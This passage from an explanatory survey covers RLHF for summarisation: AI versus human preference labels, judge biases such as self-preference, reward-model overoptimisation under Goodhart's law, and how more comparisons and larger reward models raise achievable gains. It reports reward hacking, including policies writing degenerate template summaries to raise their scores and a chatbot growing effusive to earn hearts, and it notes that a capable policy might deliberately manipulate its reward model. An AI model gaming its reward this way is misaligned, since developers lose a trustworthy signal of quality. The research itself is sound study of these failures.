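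Accuracy on held-out pairs rose from 78.8% to 88.0% with human labels for 7% of the data, or about 6,500 pairs. The same number of human labels on randomly chosen pairs helped much less. But the 88% is inflated, because Xu and colleagues had first reversed the 20% of the original human labels that a reward model trained on the full set contradicted. This may have corrected real mistakes, but it also made the "human" answers easier for a reward model to predict.

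They then trained summarisers with DPO on each set of labels and used Claude 3.5 Sonnet to compare their summaries with an imitation model's. The win rate was 59.2% with GPT-4o's labels, 59.4% with the original human labels and 62.3% with the targeted mixture. Replacing every human label with GPT-4o's therefore made almost no difference on TL;DR, at least when judged by another model. The mixture's lead of about three points is small but promising.

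In *Hybrid Preferences*, a study outside summarisation, Miranda, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained a model to predict which pairs of responses would benefit most from human labels. Combining human and language-model labels produced better reward models than using either alone. Human labels helped particularly with requests that were moderately complex or raised moderate safety concerns.

### Reasons and written criteria

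Many judges now have to write something before they choose. The TL;DR judge in *KL-Regularised Q-Learning* (2025) writes one sentence comparing the summaries and then gives its preference. This may help only a little. In Lee and colleagues' test, asking for an explanation raised agreement with human judgements by 1.4 points when the instruction was one line long and by 0.6 points when it was detailed.

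Scoring summaries separately may help more. *Unifying Stable Optimization and Reference Regularization in RLHF* (2026) reports that on 1,000 TL;DR pairs, a model's separate scores matched human choices more often than its direct comparisons did. This may be because a model that scores one summary at a time can't favour the first or second position. People, however, compare summaries more consistently than they score them.

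Written criteria make a language model's scores easier to check, but they can also introduce errors. In *SAW* (2026), the judge sees the Reddit post and the poster's TL;DR, and a summary must capture the main conflict or conclusion in that TL;DR to get the top score. On the first-date post, an accurate summary could lose points for leaving out the three-year relationship, which the poster had described misleadingly.

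A rubric divides the judgement into yes-or-no criteria, and the share met can serve as the reward. *Autorubric* (2026) tested this on 402 requests with about seven criteria each, and the judging cost about $12 for 50 training steps. The average score rose from 0.774 to 0.825 before falling. Style, phrasing and format improved most, while some criteria about content and facts remained unmet. This pattern would be a serious problem in a summariser, because fluent summaries can still be wrong.

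Adding up the criteria an answer meets also loses information, since two answers can meet different criteria and get the same total. *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory* (Yazdani, Souri and colleagues, 2026) instead estimates quality from the whole pattern of passes and failures, using a statistical model that accounts for how well each criterion separates good answers from bad ones. On difficult medical and scientific criteria, this method scored 2.8 to 5.6 points higher than GRPO, a common reinforcement learning method.

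### Biases on summaries

Model judges and people both favour long answers. *MTalk-Bench* (2025) measured a length bias of 17.3% in models and 12.9% in people on spoken dialogue. Using a model may therefore strengthen a bias that human labels already have. Length bias had little effect in Lee and colleagues' experiment, where the two policies' summaries were almost equally long.

In *Blind to the Human Touch*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2026) removed most of the effect of length by using human summaries of 95 to 105 words and asking models to write about 100. Nine language models with roughly 1 to 12 billion parameters judged each pair of human and model summaries in both orders. They rarely chose the human summary. Most favoured the model's summary more strongly when it shared fewer words and phrases with the human one, even if a model with only 1 billion parameters had written it.

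Fang and colleagues interpret this as a bias towards machine-written text, but they didn't ask people which summaries were better. Half of their material came from CNN/DM, where the human summaries have known weaknesses, so some of the judges' choices may have been right.

*Summarization is Not Dead Yet* used much stronger judges, which preferred the human summaries. They rated the human summaries higher for informativeness and faithfulness, while models matched or slightly beat people on coherence and conciseness in several cases. So judges don't always prefer machine-written summaries. But the human summaries also came from different datasets, so the size of the judge may not be the only reason for the difference.

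Leaving out a model's scores for its own work, as that test did, is a sensible precaution. *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (2024) fine-tuned models to recognise their own writing, then tested them on news summaries. In one series of tests, the recognition score rose from 0.63 after 2 training examples to 0.90 after 500, and the preference for their own summaries rose from 0.62 to 0.90. But the bias varies between models. In *Towards Multi-dimensional Evaluation of LLM Summarization across Domains and Languages* (2025), Claude 3.5 Sonnet rated its own summaries higher than other judges did, while Llama 3.1 70B rated its own lower. As *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026) points out, a model may also prefer its own text because that text is better.

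### Where developers still pay for human judgement

For ordinary summaries, a language model can now make most of the training comparisons. Developers still need people to set up and check that model, to judge the cases it is likely to get wrong, and to test the finished summariser. If the same model makes the training comparisons and tests the summariser, the test will miss any bias the summariser has learned from that model.

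Human checks of model judges can be small. In *High Fidelity Textual User Representation over Heterogeneous Sources via Reinforcement Learning* (2026), people annotated a few examples to help the researchers improve the judge's prompt, then verified the judge's scores and reasons. *Low-Resource Preference Adaptation of LLMs via Activation-Based Label Propagation* (2026) includes a small human test of chatbot answers, in which people favoured the same side as the model judge in all six comparisons.

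Developers also pay for expertise that a general-purpose model may lack. *This doctor is training AI to do her job* (Gold, 2026) describes an emergency doctor who grades medical answers for Mercor, a company that supplies experts to AI developers. Mercor's experts write a rubric with others in their field, then grade answers with it. Some earn hundreds of dollars an hour. Lee and colleagues recommend treating trained human experts as the standard in medicine and law.

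People are harder to replace when the question is what they want. *PrivacyAlign* (2026) uses human comparisons to teach AI agents what information to share and what to withhold. Several people judge each case and explain their choices, and a model then applies those judgements to new answers. People often hold different views on such questions, so a single model's answer can't represent them all.

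The market seems to be moving away from simple labels. According to *AI 数据公司凶猛* (2026), an article on the Chinese business news site 虎嗅网, AI developers increasingly buy tasks, simulated environments and programs that check answers. They still buy human preferences, but Lambert notes that the balance between human and AI preference data in the latest models is unknown.

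## What happens when a summariser is optimised too hard against its reward model?

If a summariser keeps training against the same reward model, its summaries improve for a while and then get worse, even though their scores keep rising. Researchers call this overoptimisation. The proxy reward is the score that training pushes up, and the gold reward is the score or human judgement that researchers treat as the truth. Overoptimisation is a case of Goodhart's law, the adage that "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure".

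### What labellers saw in 2020

To measure the effect, Stiennon and colleagues used PPO to train policies against an earlier version of their reward model, varying the KL penalty, and asked labellers to compare the resulting summaries with the posters' own TL;DRs. The researchers could then use the Bradley–Terry formula to convert the reward model's scores into predicted win rates and compare these with the labellers' choices.

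Light optimisation improved the summaries. With more optimisation, the reward model's predicted win rate kept rising, but the actual win rate fell behind and then declined. Eventually, the policies with the highest scores tended to be the ones labellers liked least.

The paper includes samples from a policy 250 nats from the imitation model. If that difference is spread evenly over 48 tokens, each token is about 180 times as probable as under the imitation model. For the main 6.7-billion-parameter policy, the figure is 1.3 times.

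One post is about a landlord who has left a broken fridge unrepaired for a month. The policy's summary begins "landlord stubbornly postponees gettin fridge repair despite tried reasonable compromise offer???" It then mentions damage to the lease, insults the landlord and ends with "pls halp". The other samples follow nearly the same template, in which somebody stubbornly does something or puts off doing it, often despite a compromise offer. Three question marks follow, then the misspelt phrase "negatively effecting" and a plea for help. Even the summary of a post about a 28-year-old who wants to learn gymnastics follows this template.

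The researchers note that these summaries still convey the rough gist of the posts, though unevenly. One poster's TL;DR complains about a replacement at work who watches Netflix all day, and the policy's version doesn't mention Netflix. Summaries this bad are easy to catch. The start of the decline is probably harder to notice, because the summaries may still look normal while their reward model scores rise steadily.

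Huang and colleagues report an accidental example in the open reproduction. The two 1-billion-parameter policies that learned to leave out the spaces between words got higher rewards even after the KL penalty, so they did better on the training objective.

### Optimising ROUGE

Overoptimisation also happens with ROUGE, and it starts sooner than with a reward model. Stiennon and colleagues drew up to 2,048 summaries of each post from the 1.3-billion-parameter imitation model and kept the one that scored highest on either ROUGE or one of three reward models. As the number of samples grew, the quality of the summaries chosen by ROUGE peaked earlier and substantially lower than with any of the reward models. One of those reward models was trained on about 75% as many comparisons as the final ones.

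A summary can get a perfect ROUGE score only by repeating the poster's TL;DR, which would give labellers no reason to prefer it to the original. ROUGE also becomes less informative as summaries improve. It agreed with labellers on about 57% of comparisons between summaries from the imitation models, but when both summaries came from a policy trained on human feedback, agreement fell to about 50%, no better than chance. The reward models still agreed with labellers on 62% of those harder comparisons.

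Best-of-2,048 is only 6.6 nats from the imitation model, so this test gives little evidence of how well the reward models would perform under much stronger optimisation.

### A reward model in place of people

Measuring these curves precisely with people is expensive, because the differences are often small and so each point needs many comparisons. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, therefore used a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the gold standard in place of people. They trained smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on the gold model's labels for pairs of responses. They then optimised policies against the proxies and checked every result with the gold model, at almost no cost.

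The researchers generated 100,000 comparisons and kept 10% for testing. They always labelled the response with the higher gold score as preferred, so the labels had none of the inconsistency of human choices. Most policies had 1.2 billion parameters. The prompts were instructions for many kinds of language task, so this was not a summarisation experiment. The researchers did see similar-looking curves in a question-answering setting.

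In one of their examples, a proxy with 12 million parameters goes wrong when choosing the best answer to "What is full of holes but still holds water?" From 10 samples, it picks "A sponge", which it scores at 0.23 and the gold model scores at 0.48. From 100, it picks an answer about a tornado, which it scores at 0.90 and the gold model at −0.34. From 30,000, it picks one about a pothole, which it scores at 0.95 and the gold model at 0.55.

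The gold model therefore scores the pothole higher than the sponge, which few people would do. It is a convenient ground truth for an experiment, but it also makes mistakes. The researchers also warn that the gold and proxy models may be more alike than people and a reward model are.

### Two curves and their peaks

Gao and colleagues plotted the gold score against the square root of the KL divergence, $d = \sqrt{\text{KL}}$. There is a good reason for the square root. Suppose the starting policy's scores follow a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$. The most efficient way to raise the average is an exponential tilt, which shifts the whole distribution up by some amount $m$ without changing its width. The KL divergence between the two distributions is $m^2/2\sigma^2$, so

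$$m = \sigma\sqrt{2\,\text{KL}} = \sqrt{2}\,\sigma d.$$

The score therefore rises linearly with $d$. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, prove that no policy can improve the gold reward by more than this amount if gold rewards are normally distributed. Best-of-8, at 1.2 nats, could gain at most 1.55 standard deviations by this formula. With a perfect reward model it would gain about 1.42, close to the limit.

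With an imperfect proxy, the gold score bends away from the straight line. Gao and colleagues found that two formulas describe it well:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta\log d).$$

The starting policy scores 0. The coefficient $\alpha$ sets the early improvement, and $\beta$ sets how strongly the curve bends down. Both are fitted separately for each method and can depend on the size of the proxy and the number of comparisons. This $\beta$ is unrelated to the strength of the KL penalty.

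The slope of the best-of-$n$ curve is $\alpha - 2\beta d$. Setting it to zero puts the peak at

$$d = \frac{\alpha}{2\beta}, \qquad R = \frac{\alpha^2}{4\beta}.$$

For reinforcement learning the slope is $\alpha - \beta\log d - \beta$, which gives

$$d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}, \qquad R = \beta e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}.$$

The following numbers are illustrative and use $\beta = 0.2$ for both methods, with $\alpha = 1$ for best-of-$n$ and $\alpha = 0.6$ for reinforcement learning.

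| KL in nats | $d$ | Gold score, best-of-$n$ | Gold score, reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| 6.25 | 2.5 | 1.25 (peak) | 1.04 |
| 9 | 3 | 1.20 | 1.14 |
| 25 | 5 | 0 | 1.39 |
| 54.6 | 7.39 | below 0 | 1.48 (peak) |
| 100 | 10 | below 0 | 1.39 |
| 400 | 20 | below 0 | 0.02 |

In this example, best-of-$n$ peaks at about 1,400 samples and would need around 200 billion to lose the whole gain, so in practice it usually requires too much compute before over-optimisation does serious harm. Reinforcement learning has no similar built-in limit, because training can continue past the peak. However, its gold score stays within about 6% of its maximum between 25 and 100 nats, so stopping at slightly the wrong time lowers the score only a little.

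Gao and colleagues found the formulas by trying different curves on the data, not by deriving them from a theory. They chose the one for best-of-$n$ using results for up to 1,000 samples, about 6 nats, and it then predicted the results for up to 60,000, about 10 nats. The reinforcement learning formula can't be right near the starting point, where its slope is infinite, but an alternative without this defect extrapolated substantially worse.

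The second formula also gives a rough idea of what fresh human comparisons could achieve. Suppose researchers divide the distance $d$ into $k$ equal rounds and train a new reward model before each. If every round follows the same curve from its own starting point, the total is

$$k\cdot\frac{d}{k}\left(\alpha - \beta\log\frac{d}{k}\right) = d(\alpha - \beta\log d + \beta\log k).$$

With four rounds, the peak score of 1.48 in the example would become about 3.5. That is surely too optimistic, because it assumes that the last round can add as much as the first. Gao and colleagues expect the formula to fail when the rounds become too short.

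### Reinforcement learning uses far more KL

Reinforcement learning needed a much larger KL divergence from the starting policy than best-of-$n$ did, both to achieve the same improvement and to overoptimise. With best-of-$n$, this divergence grows only with the logarithm of $n$. In reinforcement learning without a penalty, each update builds on the last, and the divergence grows roughly with the square of the number of steps.

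OpenAI's 2020 summariser had a KL divergence of 14 nats, which would correspond to choosing the best of about 3.3 million samples. This doesn't show that the summariser was optimised that hard, because KL divergence also counts changes that have no effect on a policy's score, such as always choosing one of two equally good phrasings.

The proxy score is a better common scale for comparing reinforcement learning with best-of-$n$. When Gao and colleagues plotted the gold score against it, the two methods looked much more alike, as they had in OpenAI's 2020 experiments. Reinforcement learning still needed a larger rise in the proxy score at first to match best-of-$n$, but it eventually reached a higher gold score.

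Larger policies did not overoptimise sooner. The gold scores of policies with 1.2 and 6 billion parameters peaked at almost the same KL divergence.

### The KL penalty as early stopping

Developers add a KL penalty partly to prevent overoptimisation, but Gao and colleagues found that it made no measurable difference to the gold score at a given distance from the starting policy. A stronger penalty made the policy settle at a shorter distance, much as ending training earlier would.

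The penalty raised the proxy score at a given distance from the starting policy, but not the gold score. This widened the gap between the two, so the researchers left the penalty out of their other experiments. PPO still limited the size of each update, which also slows the policy's movement away from its starting point. The researchers couldn't explain why this indirect restraint seemed to cause less overoptimisation than an explicit penalty.

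They caution that the result may be particularly sensitive to the training settings. The penalty is still useful because early stopping requires knowing when to stop. With a gold model, this can be read from a graph, but using human judgements requires paying for comparisons throughout training. Reusing a penalty that has worked before avoids most of that expense, although it won't reveal when a new reward model needs a different one.

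### Why noise alone isn't enough

Some disappointment is inevitable even with a well-behaved reward model. Suppose its score is $\hat X = X + Z$, where $X$ is a summary's true quality and $Z$ is independent random error. A summary with a very high score is probably good, but it has probably also been lucky with the error. If both parts are normally distributed, its expected quality is

$$\mathbb{E}[X\mid \hat X=\hat x] = \mathbb{E}[X] + \big(\hat x-\mathbb{E}[X]-\mathbb{E}[Z]\big)\frac{\text{Var}(X)}{\text{Var}(X)+\text{Var}(Z)}.$$

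The fraction is the covariance of $X$ with $\hat X$, which equals $\text{Var}(X)$, divided by the variance of $\hat X$. If true quality has a variance of 1 and the error a variance of 0.5, the fraction is two thirds. If a summary then scores 3 points above the mean, its expected true quality is only 2 points above the mean. This effect is called regressional Goodhart, a term from a classification that David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant published in 2018.

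But the fraction is always positive. However hard a policy optimises such a score, a higher score still means a better summary on average, only by less than it seems. The gold score would rise in a straight line with $d$, just less steeply than the proxy score. Since the real curves turn down, either the error isn't normal or it isn't independent of quality. (Gao and colleagues show that about the same formula holds for any small, bounded error, so a slightly odd distribution wouldn't be enough.)

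Gao et al. (2022) think the main cause of the decline is extremal Goodhart, which occurs when optimisation takes the policy outside the range where the proxy was accurate. For example, if longer answers were always better in the training comparisons, the reward model might learn to reward length without limit. The strange summaries in the 2020 samples fit this explanation, since labellers had presumably judged nothing like them before the reward model was trained. On this reading, $\beta$ mostly measures how badly the proxy fails on unfamiliar text, while ordinary noise makes $\alpha$ smaller than the slope of the proxy score.

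Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, describe a case in which a proxy's error averages zero at every level of quality, but selecting for higher proxy scores can still lower true quality. True quality follows a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The proxy is exact for outputs more than one standard deviation from the mean, but adds noise with a standard deviation of 2 to the scores of the mediocre ones in between. Outputs with a proxy score above 1 then have an average quality of about 0.74. For those above 3, the average is only about 0.34, because most of them are mediocre outputs whose scores were raised by noise. A reward model can therefore be unbiased and still lead to a decline in quality if its errors are larger for some kinds of summary than for others.

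Two other possibilities are harder to detect in these experiments. Length might correlate with quality only because informative answers tend to be long, in which case adding words without information wouldn't help. A sufficiently capable policy might also deliberately manipulate its reward model. Gao and colleagues thought their models were too weak to do this, and warned that their formulas might fail for models that could.

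### When a KL penalty can't help

A KL penalty limits the average change in the policy's behaviour, so it may do little to discourage a very rare output with an enormous score. Suppose the imitation model writes a particular abnormal summary once in a billion attempts, and the reward model mistakenly gives it 1,000 points. A policy that writes it 1% of the time, and otherwise behaves as before, raises its average reward by about 10 without improving its other summaries. Its KL divergence from the imitation model is only about 0.15 nats, so with a coefficient of 0.05, the penalty is less than 0.01 points.

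Kwa and colleagues prove that such policies always exist if the scores under the starting model are heavy-tailed, meaning that extreme values become rarer more slowly than exponentially. To get an average gain of $c$, a policy needs to produce scores above some threshold $t$ with probability of about $c/t$. The KL cost is then roughly

$$\frac{c}{t}\log\frac{1}{P(\text{score}>t)}.$$

With a heavy tail, the logarithm grows more slowly than $t$, so the KL divergence required shrinks towards zero as the threshold rises. If the extreme scores come from the reward model's errors and not from real quality, a policy's reward can grow without limit while its summaries get no better. A fixed cap on KL wouldn't prevent this. But the proof only shows that such policies exist, and reinforcement learning might never find one.

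If the errors are light-tailed and independent of quality, weakening the penalty instead makes the true quality of the optimal policy rise without limit, provided that quality has no upper bound.

Kwa and colleagues tested two open reward models, with about 1.4 and 7 billion parameters, and the scores of both appeared to be light-tailed. The larger model's scores for 16,000 texts written by a language model were approximately normal. The researchers also searched for token sequences with unusually high scores. Writing the best one 1% of the time would have increased the KL divergence by about 13 nats and the average reward by less than 0.03, so it was not an efficient way to raise the reward. However, the search covered only a tiny part of the possible texts, and light-tailed scores suggest, but don't prove, that the errors are light-tailed.

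Heavy tails therefore probably did not cause the decline in Gao and colleagues' experiments. Kwa and colleagues think the more likely cause is that the errors depend on quality, so text that exploits the reward model also tends to be bad. They concede that OpenAI's reward models might have had heavier tails than the open models.

### The same curve without a reward model

DPO also overoptimises, even though it has no separate reward model to exploit. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters on TL;DR. They compared DPO with two related methods, SLiC and IPO. SLiC stops widening the gap between the implied scores of two summaries once it reaches a set margin, while IPO also narrows the gap if it grows beyond its target. For each method and model size,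 they tried seven strengths of KL constraint and used GPT-4 to compare the resulting summaries with the reference summaries.

As the policies moved further from the starting model, win rates rose and then fell. The smallest model began to overoptimise almost immediately, while the largest model trained with IPO showed little or no decline. With loose constraints, most policies did best after seeing a quarter of the comparisons and got worse over the rest of a single pass through the dataset.

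Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning fitted these win rates well, with half the error of a quadratic in KL. But a quadratic in $d$, the form of the best-of-$n$ formula, fitted about as well. The data support a rise and then a fall in win rate, but they don't show which formula describes it.

The usual explanation cannot apply here, because the policy never writes new summaries for a reward model to score wrongly. Rafailov and colleagues point out that the comparisons leave most of the policy's behaviour undetermined. Suppose one labeller prefers summary A to B, another prefers B to A, and nobody has seen C. If the starting model was equally likely to write A and B, the DPO loss is lowest when the policy is also equally likely to write them. A policy that writes each half the time meets this condition, but so does one that almost always writes C and is equally likely to write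 A or B the rest of the time. In a small artificial task, all three methods shifted substantial probability to sequences absent from the training data.

The usual training statistics were not useful for detecting over-optimisation. Among models of the same size, the accuracy of the implied scores on preference pairs was not clearly related to the win rate.

### Human evidence since 2020

The clearest later evidence from people comes from *AlpacaFarm* (2023), which concerns chatbot instructions and predates most of this theory. It used human preferences both to train the reward model and to judge the results. Win rates again rose and then fell as optimisation increased. When plain GPT-4 judgements replaced the human ones, the decline disappeared, and best-of-1,024 looked much better than PPO, contrary to the human results. Reproducing the human pattern required using several different simulated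 annotators and adding random noise to their choices.

A consistent judge can hide a problem that appears with real people, which is a serious concern for tests that use a language model throughout. But inconsistent labels can't be the only cause of the problem, because Gao and colleagues found a decline with perfectly consistent labels.

In the largest test with real users, positive reactions rose across the reward weights tested, rather than peaking and then falling. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, trained a reward model at Meta to predict when users would react to a chatbot's message with a heart. They trained three chatbots, giving this reward a weight of 0, 0.1 or 0.3 and keeping the weights for helpfulness and safety fixed. They then tested each chatbot on at least a million prompts. Heart reactions rose by 9.7% with a weight of 0.1 and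 by 28% with a weight of 0.3.

The proxy and the human behaviour it predicted therefore still moved together. But helpfulness, as scored by another reward model, fell, and it fell more at the higher weight. The chatbot also became more effusive and sometimes ended with lines like "Bye! Sending Love!" Hearts were themselves a proxy for satisfaction, so a reward model can predict people's reactions correctly even as the chatbot gets worse at what the developer wants. A synthetic experiment can't detect this if it treats its gold score as the truth.

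Other human checks are much smaller. For *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF* (2025), two of the researchers judged 200 responses from different stages of a PPO run that used their own safeguard. One preferred the policy's response to the reference 70.0% of the time and the other 71.5%, close to GPT-5-nano's 68.5%. The similar rates support using GPT-5-nano as a judge in this case, but 200 examples spread over a whole run are too few to show how human preference changed during training.

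Most of the newer curves still rely on substitutes for human judges. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) notes that nearly all earlier studies were synthetic, because human judges are expensive and can't supply scores continuously during training. Its own, more realistic test uses GPT-4o in place of human judges. *RePO* (2025) reports that win rates judged by GPT-4 rise and then fall for another method of learning directly from preferences. Gao and colleagues' formula fits this curve well, but the horizontal axis is the average gap between implied scores instead of KL divergence, so the fit doesn't directly confirm the original law.

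Gold reward models also remain common. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) uses a 7-billion-parameter gold model to label data for a 410-million-parameter policy. Aouad and colleagues used a 70-billion-parameter gold model with much smaller proxies, and studied best-of-$n$ with up to 8,192 samples (about 8 nats). They also simulated reinforcement learning by reweighting those samples. They leave training policies and testing with human preferences, among other steps, for future work.

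## How much do more comparisons and larger reward models help?

More comparisons and larger reward models both improve accuracy, but with diminishing returns. Stiennon and colleagues trained seven reward models, with 160 million to 13 billion parameters, on about 8,000 to 64,000 human comparisons. Doubling the number of comparisons raised accuracy on held-out comparisons by about 1.1 percentage points, and doubling the model's size raised it by about 1.8.

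At those rates, doubling the size of the reward model helps about as much as tripling the number of comparisons. Tripling OpenAI's dataset would take about 130,000 new human judgements, which would cost roughly $170,000 at the $1.30 per label that Banerjee and colleagues assume. A larger reward model instead requires more computing, because it scores every summary the policy writes during training.

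The gain from size was similar on news articles, which the reward models had never trained on. The 1.3-billion-parameter model agreed with labellers 62.4% of the time and the 6.7-billion-parameter model 66.5%, a gain of about 1.7 percentage points per doubling of model size.

These rates don't carry over to every dataset. For a chat assistant, *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) gives a rough formula for accuracy with $P$ parameters and $D$ comparisons:

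$$\text{accuracy} \approx 0.72 + 0.007\log\frac{P}{10^{11}} + 0.015\log\frac{D}{80{,}000}.$$

If these are natural logarithms, doubling the data adds about 1.0 point, close to OpenAI's figure, but doubling the model's size adds only 0.5. In the same paper, the behaviour of reward models trained on OpenAI's summary comparisons changed sharply between a few hundred million and a few billion parameters, which made simple predictions difficult. OpenAI's average of 1.8 points per doubling of model size may therefore include a jump in that range.

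### The ceiling on accuracy

No reward model can predict every label, because people disagree. The most accurate model possible would always pick the summary that most labellers prefer. In the wedding-dress example, four labellers chose one summary and three chose the other, so even a perfect reward model would match only 57% of their choices. Across a whole dataset, the highest possible accuracy is the average share of labellers in the majority.

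OpenAI's 6.7-billion-parameter reward model, trained on all the comparisons, came close to the accuracy of a single labeller. Labellers agreed with one another 72% of the time. If each labeller picks the better summary 83% of the time and errs independently, as in the simple model used earlier, then a reward model could agree with a labeller at most 83% of the time. Going from 72% to 83% at 1.1 points per doubling of the data would take ten doublings, or about 66 million comparisons. This estimate is optimistic, because progress has to slow down near the ceiling.

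Mistakes in the test labels also make improvements look smaller than they are. If labellers are right 83% of the time and the reward model's mistakes are independent of theirs, each extra point of real accuracy raises measured accuracy by 0.66 points. Under those assumptions, doubling the data adds about 1.7 points of real accuracy, and doubling the model's size adds about 2.7.

### The first 2,000 comparisons

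Gao and colleagues trained reward models of many sizes on different amounts of data labelled by their gold model. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, models of every size did little better than guessing, and optimising against them barely improved the gold score. Above that threshold, all of them improved steadily with more data, and the larger ones generally improved faster.

The researchers checked whether the models just needed more training steps. Going through the same comparisons four times instead of once made no difference to the gold score, while training once on four times as many comparisons helped substantially, so the benefit came from having more distinct comparisons.

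Larger reward models needed almost as many comparisons as small ones to pass the threshold. Gao and colleagues caution that this contradicts other results inside OpenAI and may be specific to their set-up. The threshold surely depends on the task, since Christiano and colleagues had trained simulated robots with about 700 comparisons. It could also be higher with human labels, which are less consistent than a gold model's.

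A larger reward model can also be optimised further before the gold score starts to fall. In Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning, $R = d(\alpha - \beta\log d)$, the coefficient $\alpha$ stayed about the same for every size of reward model, while $\beta$, which bends the curve down, fell smoothly as the model grew. In an illustrative case with $\alpha = 0.6$, lowering $\beta$ from 0.2 to 0.15 doubles the peak gold score from about 1.5 to 3.0 and moves the peak from 55 nats to about 400. A gain of a couple of points in accuracy may therefore understate the value of a better reward model.

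More data also raised the gold score and reduced overoptimisation, but the researchers found no equally simple rule for how the coefficients depend on the amount of data. They found weak evidence that reward models with the same loss on held-out comparisons are equally robust to optimisation, whether that loss came from a larger model or more data. If that's right, a team can choose between a larger reward model and more comparisons based on cost.

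### How much improvement a set of comparisons can support

Aouad and colleagues looked for the missing rule. They asked how much a policy can improve if it has only $M$ comparisons to learn from and can move at most $K$ nats from its starting point. Their answer is that the achievable gain grows roughly as

$$\sqrt{\min\{\log M,\,K\}}.$$

The theory treats writing a good response as picking one from a large stock. The true quality of each response is an independent draw from a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$. Each prompt makes a random fraction $p$ of the stock usable. Labellers compare $M$ pairs of responses without knowing which prompt will come up. The policy then receives the prompt and uses the comparisons to pick a usable response, staying within $K$ nats of a starting policy whose choices don't depend on quality.

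In reality, a summary of one post is useless as a summary of another. The fraction $p$, which nobody can measure directly, stands in for how much the judgements about some prompts help with a new one, and $pM$ is the effective number of comparisons for that new prompt.

The main theorem limits the average gain in quality over the starting policy:

$$\text{gain} \le \sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}.$$

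The proof derives two separate limits, and the gain can't exceed either of them. To get the one from the KL budget, let $R$ be the quality of the chosen response and $\mu$ the average quality. A standard inequality states that, for any function $f$, the average of $f$ under a new distribution is at most the KL divergence plus $\log \mathbb{E}[e^f]$ under the old one. Take $f = t(R-\mu)$ for some positive number $t$. The starting policy chooses without regard to quality, so for a normal distribution the last term is at most $t^2\sigma^2/2$. Dividing by $t$ gives

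$$\text{gain} \le \frac{K}{t} + \frac{t\sigma^2}{2}.$$

This holds for every $t$. The right-hand side is smallest at $t = \sqrt{2K}/\sigma$, where it equals $\sigma\sqrt{2K}$.

The limit from the data starts from the fact that $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ responses. The policy knows nothing about the rest, so choosing one of them gains nothing on average. At best, it picks the highest-quality usable response among those that labellers have compared, and on average at most $2pM$ of these are usable. Let $Z$ be the gain from that ideal choice, or zero if nothing compared is both usable and above average. The exponential of a maximum is no larger than the sum of the exponentials, so

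$$e^{t\,\mathbb{E}[Z]} \le \mathbb{E}\big[e^{tZ}\big] \le 1 + 2pM\,e^{t^2\sigma^2/2} \le (1+2pM)\,e^{t^2\sigma^2/2}.$$

Taking logarithms, dividing by $t$ and choosing the best $t$ as before gives $\sigma\sqrt{2\log(1+2pM)}$.

This part of the proof would still hold if the policy had access to the exact quality of every response that labellers had compared. It therefore applies however the reward model is fitted, and even if the labels are perfectly consistent.

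Aouad and colleagues also show that a policy can come reasonably close to the limit. They take about $\sqrt{2M}$ responses and compare every pair, using all $M$ comparisons to get a complete ranking. The policy then draws a random group of usable responses, small enough to stay within the KL budget, and picks the highest-ranked one. With large budgets, the gain is about $\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\log(p\sqrt{M})\}}$. Since $\log\sqrt{M}$ is half of $\log M$, the guaranteed gain is within a factor of about $\sqrt{2}$ of the upper limit. With enough comparisons, this holds even if the labels are inconsistent, because the best responses still rank near the top by share of wins.

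### What the formula means in practice

The two limits are equal when $K = \log(1+2pM)$, so a team should let the policy's KL divergence grow with the logarithm of the number of comparisons. If it grows more slowly, the policy improves less than it could. Faster growth can't bring any more improvement and risks overoptimisation.

| Effective comparisons ($pM$) | Useful KL budget, in nats | Greatest possible gain, in units of $\sigma$ |
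|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 7.6 | 3.9 |
| 10,000 | 9.9 | 4.5 |
| 100,000 | 12.2 | 4.9 |
| 1,000,000 | 14.5 | 5.4 |

Going from a thousand effective comparisons to a million therefore raises the data's limit by a factor of only about 1.4.

The formula is more useful for judging how the budget should change when a team collects more data than for setting the budget itself. OpenAI's 2020 summariser moved 14 nats after training on 64,832 comparisons. Even if every comparison counted fully for every post ($p = 1$), the formula would give a useful budget of 11.8 nats, though some of the summariser's 14 nats probably had no effect on quality.

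The theory also doesn't explain why quality falls. The proof that the limit is nearly achievable uses an ideal reward model, whose score is the expected quality given the comparisons. Optimising further against that model neither raises nor lowers quality. The decline that Gao and colleagues measured requires a reward model with worse errors than the ideal one has.

### Testing the formula

Aouad and colleagues tested how the gain depends on $M$. They trained proxy reward models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 600 to 300,000 pairs of chatbot responses, labelled by their 70-billion-parameter gold model. For each reward model, they recorded the highest gold score that best-of-$n$ reached on 128 new prompts. They then fitted curves of the form $a + b\sqrt{\log M}$ to ten of these highest scores at a time.

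The $\sqrt{\log M}$ curves fitted very well, with $R^2$ between about 0.95 and 0.99 (1 is a perfect fit) across ten combinations of model size, label noise and optimisation method. The fit was slightly worse when random noise had changed about a third of the labels. Curves proportional to $M$ or $\sqrt{M}$ fitted far worse. For the smallest proxy with clean labels, for example, their $R^2$ values were 0.57 and 0.80, compared with 0.992 for $\sqrt{\log M}$.

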